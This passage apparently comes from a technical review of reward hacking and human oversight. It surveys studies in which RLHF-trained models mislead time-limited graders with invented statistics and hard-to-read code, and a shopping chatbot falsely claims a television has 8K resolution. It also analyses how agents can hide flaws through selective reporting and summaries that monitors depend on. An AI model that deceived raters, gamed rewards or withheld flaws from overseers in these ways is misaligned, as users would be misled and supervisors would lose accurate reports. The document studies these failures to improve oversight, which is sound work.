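| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 13.62 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 2.10 | 0.34 |

Accuracy on complete answers changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points for these four models. This matters because it is easy to achieve a low error while making the final score less useful. When Nikulkov trained the Llama model with only the first added term, at 100 times its usual weight, the error fell to 0.23, but accuracy on complete answers dropped from 92.6% to 72.8%.

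In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The ordinary model's score jumps around throughout.

Early in an answer, the coherent model underestimates answers that raters chose and overestimates those they rejected. Both biases shrink as it sees more of the answer. Even a perfect estimate would show them, because the two groups depend on how the answers turned out, which no one could know from the opening. Suppose that half of all answers with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and half with −2. The correct score for the opening is 0, which is 2 points too low for the first group and 2 points too high for the second.

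The remaining error, the final score minus the intermediate one, gives better evidence that the property holds only approximately. If the intermediate score were an exact conditional average, this error would be uncorrelated with anything in the text so far, including the score itself. Nikulkov finds a positive correlation between the error and the intermediate score. When the model gives a high score partway through, the final score tends to be higher still, so the intermediate scores are too cautious. He measured chosen and rejected answers separately here as well, but that split would make the correlation negative in the simple case where good answers all end with one score and bad ones with another.

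The prediction also depends on which model finishes the answer. It is an average over the continuations in the training data, but a policy that changes during training will continue the same opening differently. In a reinforcement learning test, Nikulkov used one fixed coherent model both to score complete answers and to predict those scores from unfinished ones. This worked about as well as the usual method, in which a separate model keeps learning to make the predictions. Both methods predict the reward model's own final score, not the answer's true quality.

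### Can one score cover every kind of quality?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that training on any finite evaluation leads an agent to neglect some aspect of quality. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort towards the tasks an employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's model, quality has N dimensions, the evaluation covers K of them, and the agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the evaluation, rather than the user's real values, drives the agent's behaviour.

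Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between the correctness and the security of a program. The user cares equally about both, and the level of each is the square root of the effort put into it. The best division is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluation rewards only correctness, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the agent acts as if security also counted, with a weight of 0.5. It then puts 80 units into correctness and 20 into security, and total quality falls to 13.4. More generally, by Proposition 1 in the paper, the agent never puts more than the best amount of effort into a dimension outside the evaluation, and the user always ends up worse off.

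Wang and Huang argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, even if a complex reward model judges the whole output at once. The agent can improve only in the direction that raises the score, and the feedback does not control changes that leave the score the same.

But a single number can depend on every defect. In their own model, the user's objective is one number, the weighted sum of all N qualities. If the evaluation returned that sum, the agent in the example would weight correctness and security equally and split its effort 50-50 between them, which is ideal even though K is 1 and N is 2. Some changes, such as slightly more correctness for slightly less security, would leave the score the same, but they would do no harm because the user would be indifferent to them.

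The proof of Proposition 1 avoids this case by assuming that the evaluation rewards K separate dimensions and gives the others no weight. The neglect comes from that assumption, not from the number of scores. The result therefore applies to properties that don't affect the score, such as a vulnerability that raters never notice and that isn't correlated with anything they do notice. A single score has the disadvantage of not showing which defect lowered it. This slows learning and makes mistakes in the score harder to find, but it doesn't change which output scores best.

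Wang and Huang also argue that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools give 210. Covering them all would become impractical if each dimension needed its own check. But a test of the finished work can catch faults in many interactions, so the number of dimensions does not by itself determine how much checking is needed. Wang and Huang suggest experiments that vary the number of tools but do not report any.

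### Forecasting the real improvement

Developers can partly determine by measurement whether a score is good enough to optimise. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) presents a method for estimating in advance how much human ratings will improve when a developer optimises a substitute score, called a proxy. The method needs items that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings.

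They represent optimisation as a gradual change in how often each item appears. An item with proxy score r gets a weight proportional to exp(t·r), so a larger t favours high-scoring items more strongly. The strength of the optimisation, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For small d, the average human rating J rises by about

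A√d + B·d, where A = √2 × Cov(J, r) / (standard deviation of r).

The coefficient A measures how closely the proxy follows human ratings. B adjusts the predicted gain as the weight moves towards the highest scores, and a negative B with a positive A means the gains start to level off. For example, if the correlation between proxy and ratings is 0.5 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, A is about 0.71. At d = 0.10, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22, and a B of −0.3 reduces this to 0.19. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore lead to different gains if their values of B differ.

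Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gains on the rest. In one test, the proxy was GPT-4o's score for text summaries. At d = 0.10, favouring summaries with higher scores raised the average human rating by 0.068. The forecast was off by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.017 using A alone. A forecast based only on how much the human raters agreed with each other, and not on whether the proxy agreed with them, was off by 0.151, which is worse than predicting no improvement.

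The forecasts apply only to gentle optimisation, and Choi and colleagues checked them mainly up to d = 0.10. Generating two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one usually gives a d of about 0.19. Of the 2,101 such selections they examined, with between 2 and 64 candidates, only four fell within the checked range.

Training a real policy was also less predictable. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model on preferences from one reward model and measured the gain with another, which stood in for human raters. The gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same strength. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than predicting no gain, which was off by 0.021.

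Even a perfect forecast would predict human ratings and not true quality, because J is an average of what people said about each item.

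## People who rate answers before they can check them

A forecast of human ratings is only as useful as the ratings, and people often rate an answer before they can find out whether it is right. They may have all the evidence they need but no time to go through it, or the evidence may not exist yet because the answer is advice that nobody has acted on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave graders a few minutes to judge answers and programs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had shoppers rate a chatbot's help before and after they learned how the purchase had turned out.

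### Graders with a time limit

Wen and colleagues trained two small language models. One, based on Llama 2 7B, answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had decided the right answers. The other model, based on Deepseek-Coder 7B, wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's official tests, which numbered 34 on average.

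Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, graded answers to the reading questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students graded the programs. Graders had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgements and did not tell graders whether an output came from the model before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

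Asking these graders for feedback throughout training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used three automatic rewards instead:

- For the reading questions, a task-specific reward model learned from earlier judgements of answers and arguments, made by people without a time limit.
- Also for the reading questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots.
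- A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest official tests. In a pilot study, graders had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the graders' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one grader and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

After training, the graders approved more outputs in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely rose.

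| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Graders' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that graders accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it got wrong don't affect the comparison. In the installation log's terms, this is deceptive inflation. With the task-specific reward, the graders were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

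Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. The graders used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the graders became less accurate, depending on the reward, so the result was not due to a few gullible people either.

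Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the grader cited them as a reason to agree.

The programs became harder to read. In one pair of wrong programs, the original passed 58.1% of the official tests and the later one passed 32.6%. Graders found the mistake in the original by reading it, because its structure was clear. The later program's logic was so tangled that they relied on three tests of their own, and it passed all three.

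Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, as a control. These models produced more correct outputs, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and graders accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the substitute rewards. On the reading questions, the correctness reward did not depend on the argument, and graders often found the arguments so unconvincing that they marked themselves unsure. A developer who relied on the graders would therefore have preferred the models trained on the substitute rewards, which had not improved.

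### A reward model that never read the story

These were small models, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since criticised the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code and re-running part of the experiment. They found that the reward models for the reading questions received the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models therefore could not distinguish a true claim about the story from an equally plausible false one, and could only score how convincing the argument sounded.

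The model that wrote the answers had a similar problem. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment this left 86–88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. If a model answers the other 13% correctly and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57%. The original model already scored about 52%, so it had little room to improve except by using hints in the wording of the choices. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

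They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. With the relevant facts available, the policy could earn a higher reward by answering correctly.

The missing text was probably not the only cause of the original failure, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the failure entirely to it. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling, so the older model or its lack of reasoning must have contributed to the original fall. They also count a result as a failure only if reward rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues were concerned about approval that rises without any gain in accuracy, which could still happen with a model whose accuracy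 stays near chance.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as part of the design, because people who evaluate answers in practice also have limited information. But the graders could search the passage for three minutes, so they would miss only some of the evidence, while a reward model without the passage misses all of it. Developers sometimes use reward models that lack the relevant facts, as in the example of the student and the Pell Grant. The reading experiment is informative about such cases, but much less so about reward models that can read the same material as the graders.

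Nobody has re-tested the programming result, which is the main reason it has held up better. Wen and colleagues used a fixed rule as the reward, chosen to resemble the graders, rather than a reward model trained on the graders' ratings. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit could have encouraged dense programs, which graders find harder to read. If so, part of the effect came from the limit rather than the reward.

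Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism does not undermine the finding that graders accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained. They dispute how often ordinary training would produce such a model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

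*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot risked undermining a user's own judgement, for example by making a personal decision for them. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was lower where there were signs that the chatbot had actually distorted a user's value judgements or actions. This is weak evidence that people judge advice more harshly once they have lived with the result. Expressions of regret were often among the signs used to identify these cases, so low ratings were to be expected. The study also compared different conversations, rather than earlier and later ratings of the same one.

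### Rating a purchase after it arrives

Liang and colleagues directly compare ratings given before the outcome is known with ratings given after it, which they call **hindsight** feedback. Their chatbot advises customers of an online shop, and the quality of its advice depends on what they buy and whether it suits them. A customer who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to predict both, and the chatbot can influence the prediction.

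According to the theoretical analysis in an earlier workshop version of *RLHS*, simply delaying the feedback would already help. But waiting for real purchases would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so the method simulates the outcome:

1. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays a customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It can't see the features of the three televisions on offer and has to ask the chatbot.
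2. After the conversation, the simulated customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without buying.
3. A **world model**, which is a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome. For example, it reports that the television does not have 8K resolution.
4. The customer does the same in another shop and then chooses the shop with the better service, taking both the conversations and the outcomes into account.
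5. Training uses these choices to improve the chatbot.

Ordinary feedback leaves out the third step. With **partial hindsight**, customers learn only about the item they bought. With **oracle hindsight**, they learn everything about the outcome, including how the other items compare.

Liang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that Wen and colleagues also used. True utility measures how well the purchase served the customer, and satisfaction is the customer's rating on a rescaled range. These are the results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B:

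| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced chatbots that customers rated highly but that left them worse off. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing did not specify a resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended C.

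Training on shopping conversations also affected performance on other tasks. On a test of recognising made-up answers to questions, a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight.

### Results with human shoppers

Simulated customers provided all the training feedback, but Liang and colleagues also tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

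| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (items returned) | 64% | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome of their purchase, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. Afterwards, the better one led by more than a point. Participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true utility of their purchases for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other chatbot, so immediate ratings were more informative when the chatbot described the products accurately.

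The participants were not spending their own money. They received $1.10 for about five minutes of work, and returning an item took one click. Real customers might be more careful before a purchase and more annoyed after a bad one. The study does show that the chatbots' effect carried over from simulated customers to people.

Whether simulated customers can replace people in training is less certain. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the language model's preference matched the majority in all ten. A model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

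### Why hindsight removes an incentive

Let c be the conversation, a(c) the purchase the customer makes after it, and U(s, a) the value of purchase a if the facts about the products are s. A customer who rates immediately uses a belief b, which depends on the conversation. With simulated hindsight, the facts come from the world model's distribution W instead:

immediate value = Σ_s b(s | c) U(s, a(c))
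hindsight value = Σ_s W(s) U(s, a(c)).

The chatbot's words can change b but not W, as long as the world model does not take the conversation as input. They still affect the hindsight value by influencing what the customer buys, as good advice should.

Suppose that option B is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. Option C definitely has 8K but costs more, so it is worth 0.8. Of televisions listed without a resolution, 30% turn out to have 8K. If the chatbot falsely claims that B has 8K and the customer is 95% sure it does, B seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the false claim is rated higher than an honest recommendation of C. Once the customer can check the resolution, buying B turns out to be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 on average, so the honest recommendation is rated higher.

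Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long the hindsight has to be. Suppose the customer's true utility is a sum of rewards over time, each between r_min and r_max, and that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much, with γ below 1. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in utility between two AI policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

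With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for ordinary RLHF (N = 0). It falls to 3.1 after 10 steps and below 0.1 after 43. If the rater chooses by the same rule as the rater of the installation log, their choice probabilities also approach those of someone who sees the entire future.

The limit covers only what happens after the rater stops watching. It assumes the rater judges every earlier step correctly, and it does not cover errors in the world model. It is also a worst case, so a little more hindsight can make a particular rating less accurate. For example, if a student enjoys a course for a month and then fails it, the course looks better after that month than it did at the start.

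### More time or more information

A rater's expected squared error has the same two parts as a reward model's: the squared distance between the rater's estimate and the best estimate the view allows, and the variation in true quality among outputs with the same view. More time studying the view can reduce only the first part. Hindsight can reduce the second because it adds the outcome to the view.

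In the television example, a customer who believes the chatbot and expects 0.90 from option B has an expected squared error of 1.30² + 0.84 = 2.53. The error falls to 0.84 for a customer who works out the correct average of −0.40, and to zero for one who has seen the television's specifications.

In the real conversation, the chatbot first said that options A and C met the requirement, then recommended B and claimed that it also had 8K resolution. A careful reader could have spotted the contradiction and trusted the claim less, but rereading the conversation would not have shown which statement was true.

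For the reading questions, by contrast, the passage determines which answer is right, so the graders' errors all came from the first part. The same is true of the programs, because the code and the problem description together determine whether a program is correct. Hindsight, such as a crash report, might save a grader time, but in principle the grader could have found the fault from the code.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped. Extra time could also have a smaller effect in training than in a single test. If graders had an hour for each program, training would still favour mistakes that take more than an hour to find. Hindsight has a similar weakness, since training a chatbot on ratings given one month after a purchase does not teach it to avoid faults that appear in the second month.

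### Outcomes that come late, stay hidden or are wrong

A student may need a year to find out whether a course helped their career, whereas a customer learns a television's resolution on the day it arrives. By the time the student can rate the chatbot's advice, the developer may have replaced the chatbot several times, so the rating would apply to a version no longer in use. Other events will also have affected the student's career, and the rating may reflect them more than the advice. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

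With partial hindsight, raters learn how their own choice turned out but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. On learning that A had adjustable racks, the customer would have had no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight would have shown them that B was also suitable and cost less, but real customers seldom get such complete information.

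Similarly, customers in the human study who left without buying received no new information before their second rating, so they could not learn that the shop had stocked what they needed. Some harm also stays hidden after a purchase. The owner of a program with a security flaw may never learn that someone has used the flaw to steal data, in which case a later rating would miss the same problem as the code reviewer's.

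Showing raters an outcome can still mislead training if the reward model doesn't see it. The outcome is then hidden context, and the raters' comparisons again reflect how often each option wins rather than its average value. Suppose 70% of televisions like option B had 8K resolution. Buying B would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, half as much as C. But raters who see one outcome for each option and always choose the better one would prefer B 70% of the time. Showing them several simulated outcomes for each recommendation would make the average easier to see.

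Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, because its words do not affect them. In one test, they replaced the 70B world model with the small chatbot's own base model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. After PPO training, the true utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the 70B world model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

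A chatbot can, however, benefit from an error without influencing it. If the world model estimated that 95% of televisions without a listed resolution had 8K, it would value option B at 0.90, and training would again favour the false claim. Moderate errors do no damage in this example, because the estimate has to exceed 90% before training favours the false claim. They matter more when the alternatives are closer in value. If C were worth only 0.1, an estimate above 55% would be enough.

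It is also easy to simulate whether a television has a particular feature. Predicting the effects of medical or financial advice is much harder, and a world model could make the same errors as the chatbot if developers built both from the same base model. To find such errors, a developer could follow up a sample of real purchases, starting with the products the chatbot recommends more often after training than before.

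## A book judged through summaries of summaries

Graders who have all the evidence but too little time to read it could read a summary instead. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, where they trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise novels. A rater needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it, so they split the work into small tasks that each took a rater less than a fiftieth of that time.

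### Dividing the book

A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries. The joining and summarising repeat until one summary is left. Most books take four rounds, and most rounds shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. The program also gives the model as many earlier summaries from the same round as will fit, to help it follow the story.

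Wu and colleagues then improved the summaries with RLHF, using raters' comparisons between pairs of them. The raters judged each summary on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, but only against the text the model had received. That text was a passage from the book in the first round and a set of the model's own summaries in later rounds, so nobody compared the final summary with the book during training.

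Wu and colleagues would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered. Raters could then have used the lower summaries as an aid and checked the original whenever something seemed contradictory. They chose the simpler version because their models could take in only a limited amount of text and because looking things up would have complicated both the software and the raters' work.

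### What people who had read the books found

To test the finished model, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in its training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of the human summaries.

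The model's summaries of whole books also scored lower than its summaries in any of the separate tasks. A developer who had seen only the ratings from those tasks would have expected better book summaries. This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because they were asked whether each summary matched its input, and the input could already be wrong.

The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. Many summaries also missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

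### How errors pass upwards

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A rater at the next level, whose input mentions a proposal, would have to treat a summary that repeats the mistake as accurate and one that corrects it as inaccurate.

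A summary can also fail even when every step is reasonable. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary omits one of the book's main themes, although no rater would have had grounds to object.

The same thing could happen to the record of an agent's work. Suppose the record contains a serious flaw, and each round of summarising keeps it with probability 0.8. If the losses are independent, the flaw survives three rounds with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and the four rounds used for a typical book with probability 0.41. For the flaw to have a 90% chance of surviving four rounds, each round would have to keep it 97.4% of the time.

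The losses are unlikely to be independent, because some flaws are more noticeable than others. Suppose every level always keeps the more noticeable half of the flaws and keeps each of the others with probability 0.6. The first level still keeps 80% of all flaws on average, and the share surviving three levels rises to 61%, but only 22% of the less noticeable flaws survive. An agent trained on ratings of the final summary could therefore score well by making its flaws harder to notice.

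A reader who knows the loss rate can allow for it. If 20% of records contain a flaw and 51% of flaws reach the final summary, a summary that mentions none comes from a flawed record with probability

0.2 × 0.49 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.49) = 0.11.

This is a calibrated estimate, provided that the summaries never report flaws that don't exist.

Wu and colleagues measured part of the information loss in their own summaries by having a separate model answer questions about books and films. The model used either the final summary or the longer set of summaries one level below it. Its score for matching the wording of the correct answers was 12% lower with the final summary, at 18.5 compared with 21.0. Scores on three other measures were 7% to 18% lower. These figures do not include information lost in earlier rounds of summarising.

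How much a summary loses also depends on whether its writer knows what the reader will ask. Wu and colleagues judged that ordinary final summaries correctly answered 10 of 100 sampled questions, compared with 29 when the instructions at every level included the question. The sample was small, and some of the questions seemed to be about a different book. The method also requires the model to process the whole book again for each question. Still, the result suggests that supervisors who already know what to look for should say so before anyone summarises the record, because they can't recover omitted details from the summary later.

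Poor summaries at one level can also make the feedback at the next less reliable. Raters agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. This may be one reason training on all levels worked no better than training on the first group of passages and its summary, although Wu and colleagues could not rule out a programming error. Keeping the intermediate summaries lets a reader who doubts a claim trace it back to the original passage.

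### Taking a report at face value

A report can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose an output passed only check A, only check B, or both, and these three cases are equally likely. The report names one check that the output passed. A reader who sees "A passed" and considers only that fact rules out the case where only B passed, and concludes that the probability the output passed both is 1/2.

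Whether this is right depends on how the reporter chooses when both checks have passed. Let q be the probability that the reporter then names A. By Bayes' rule,

P(both passed | report names A) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q).

| Reporter's choice when both passed | Probability of both after "A passed" | Probability of both after "B passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Always A (q = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| A or B at random (q = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
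| Always B (q = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |

If the reporter always names A when it can, the face-value estimate is correct for "A passed" but badly wrong for "B passed", because the reporter names B only when A failed. If the reporter chooses at random, the face-value estimate is too high for both reports. Under every rule, the correct estimates average 1/3 over all outputs, but the face-value estimate is always 1/2.

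The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that he knows does not hide the prize. He has a choice of doors only if the contestant's first pick was right, just as the reporter has a choice only if both checks passed. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain such puzzles with a condition from statistics called **coarsening at random**. A report coarsens the facts if several outputs fit it. The condition requires

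P(report | w) = P(report | w′)

for any two possible outputs w and w′ that are consistent with the report. When it holds, the report contains no information beyond its literal content, and the reader can take it at face value.

The two-check reporter can't meet this condition for both reports. An output that passed only A always leads to "A passed", so an output that passed both must also always lead to "A passed". By the same reasoning, that output must always lead to "B passed", but the reporter gives only one report. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the same conflict arises whenever two possible reports can both be true of some outputs but not of all of them.

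The condition always holds if no two possible reports are consistent with the same output, as when every report gives the results of both checks. Grünwald and Halpern show in a longer version of the paper that it can also hold for partial reports, if something unrelated to the output determines what the report will cover. Suppose a coin toss decides which check to report before anyone sees the results, and the report gives that check's result, pass or fail. An output that passed both checks and one that passed only A now each lead to "A passed" half the time, so the face-value estimate of 1/2 is correct. "A passed" justifies a higher estimate here than when the reporter picks at random from the checks that passed, because this reporter might have had to write "A failed". A supervisor can use this by choosing at random which parts of an agent's record to read, instead of letting the agent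 choose them.

Reports alone do not show whether a reporter meets the condition, so someone has to examine the outputs too. Suppose half of all reports name A and half name B. The reporter may be choosing at random when an output passes both checks. But the same split could also arise if no output ever passed both checks and the reporter never had a choice.

*Updating Probabilities* concludes that taking a report at face value is justified only in quite special cases. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) therefore proposes rules for readers who don't know how the reporter chooses what to report. In the two-check example, such a reader can answer 1/3 after either report, which gives an expected squared error of 2/9 for every value of q. Any other pair of answers gives a larger expected error for at least one value of q.

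### Inferring bad news from silence

A summary that mentions no flaw should lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to 11%, because flawless records always produce such a summary and flawed ones produce it only about half the time. Reading the summary literally would wrongly leave the estimate at 20%, since it doesn't explicitly rule out a flaw. The 11% figure assumes the summariser omits flaws by accident. If it omits them deliberately, a summary that mentions no flaw can be evidence that there is one.

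In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) finds that when a salesman can withhold information about a product, buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman published a similar argument that year. Suppose an agent's program is equally likely to pass 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its tests. The agent can show the reader the test results or leave them out, and training rewards it when the reader's estimate is high.

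If every agent left out the results, the reader would expect an average of 50%, so agents with 75% or 100% would do better to show theirs. The remaining agents would then average 25%, so those with 50% would do better to show theirs too. That leaves agents with 0% and 25%, who average 12.5%, so those with 25% would also show their results. Only agents with 0% have nothing to gain from this, so a reader who sees no results can conclude that every test failed.

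This conclusion assumes that the agent has the results, that the reader knows it has them, and that the agent can't fake them and loses nothing by showing them. It also assumes that the reader is sceptical. If the reader keeps estimating 50% when a report omits the results, every agent whose results are below 50% benefits from omitting them.

If only half of the agents have run the tests, and the reader can't tell which, silence is much less informative. Agents with results of 0% or 25% now do best to leave them out and be mistaken for agents that ran no tests. The average among silent reports is

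(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 25) / 0.7 = 39%.

The reader's estimate of 39% is calibrated, but an agent that failed every test benefits from it. A developer could prevent this by requiring the tests and having a separate program record that they ran.

The other assumptions also often fail for AI agents. Yang and colleagues' study of coding reports found many false or unsupported claims, so a statement that the tests passed is not the same as the test results. A summary has limited space, so including one item may push out another. And some agents cannot show that they did nothing wrong, such as the one that stops early in the CUDA task and leaves no evidence in its log.

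Fixed headings can make gaps in a summary easier to interpret. If every summary must list the tests that were not run, an agent that leaves the list empty is claiming it ran them all, and a reader can check that claim. Without such headings, a reader can't tell whether the writer had nothing to report or thought the matter wasn't worth including.

### Summaries of what agents do

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that people who supervise many agents at once cannot follow every decision. Interfaces would have to summarise each agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. Supervisors would divide their attention among the agents, and clear rules would determine when an agent must stop and ask for human input. If those rules relied on the same summaries, however, a flaw missing from a summary would not trigger a request for help.

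Layered summaries can still improve oversight. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models as monitors that had to recognise when an agent was carrying out a malicious task on a computer. They typically succeeded 65% to 85% of the time, which is too low, according to the paper, for a monitor to be the only safeguard. Hierarchical summarisation, in which the monitor works from layers of summaries, raised the success rate. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

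A summary can help a monitor despite the losses described above, because the monitor may overlook a suspicious pattern in a long record that is easier to spot in a short account. The summary can't contain more information about the agent's work than the record itself, but it helps when it prevents more of the monitor's errors than it causes by leaving information out.

Some AI companies show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. As with the book, information can be lost more than once, because the written reasoning may already omit things that influenced the answer. If the reasoning mentions such an influence with probability 0.8, and the summary keeps it with probability 0.8, the user learns of it only 64% of the time. The company can measure the second loss by comparing the summary with the full reasoning, which these users can't see.

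### Testing what a summary retains

One way to measure what a summary loses is to hide part of the original and see how much of that part someone can restore from the summary. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this test, called masked reconstruction, to train a small model that summarises the earlier work of AI agents. They built it to save the agents from rereading their whole history, not to help people supervise them.

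Their program divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model, which does not change during training, tries to fill the gaps using the summary and the blocks that are still visible. A judge then gives each restored block two scores: recall, the share of the original content it recovered, and precision, the share of its own content that the original supports. The summary's reward is

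R = average(recall + precision) − λ × (summary length / maximum length).

For example, with a recall of 0.6, a precision of 0.8, a summary half the maximum length and λ = 0.1, the reward is 1.35. Without the length penalty, the summariser could score well by copying most of the history.

The second model may be able to guess the hidden text without the summary, so a high reconstruction score does not by itself show that the summary is good. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-3 answered many questions about books extremely well without reading any summary, presumably because it already knew the books. A fair test therefore compares scores with and without the summary. This matters less for training, because what the second model can guess unaided is the same for every summary of the same history.

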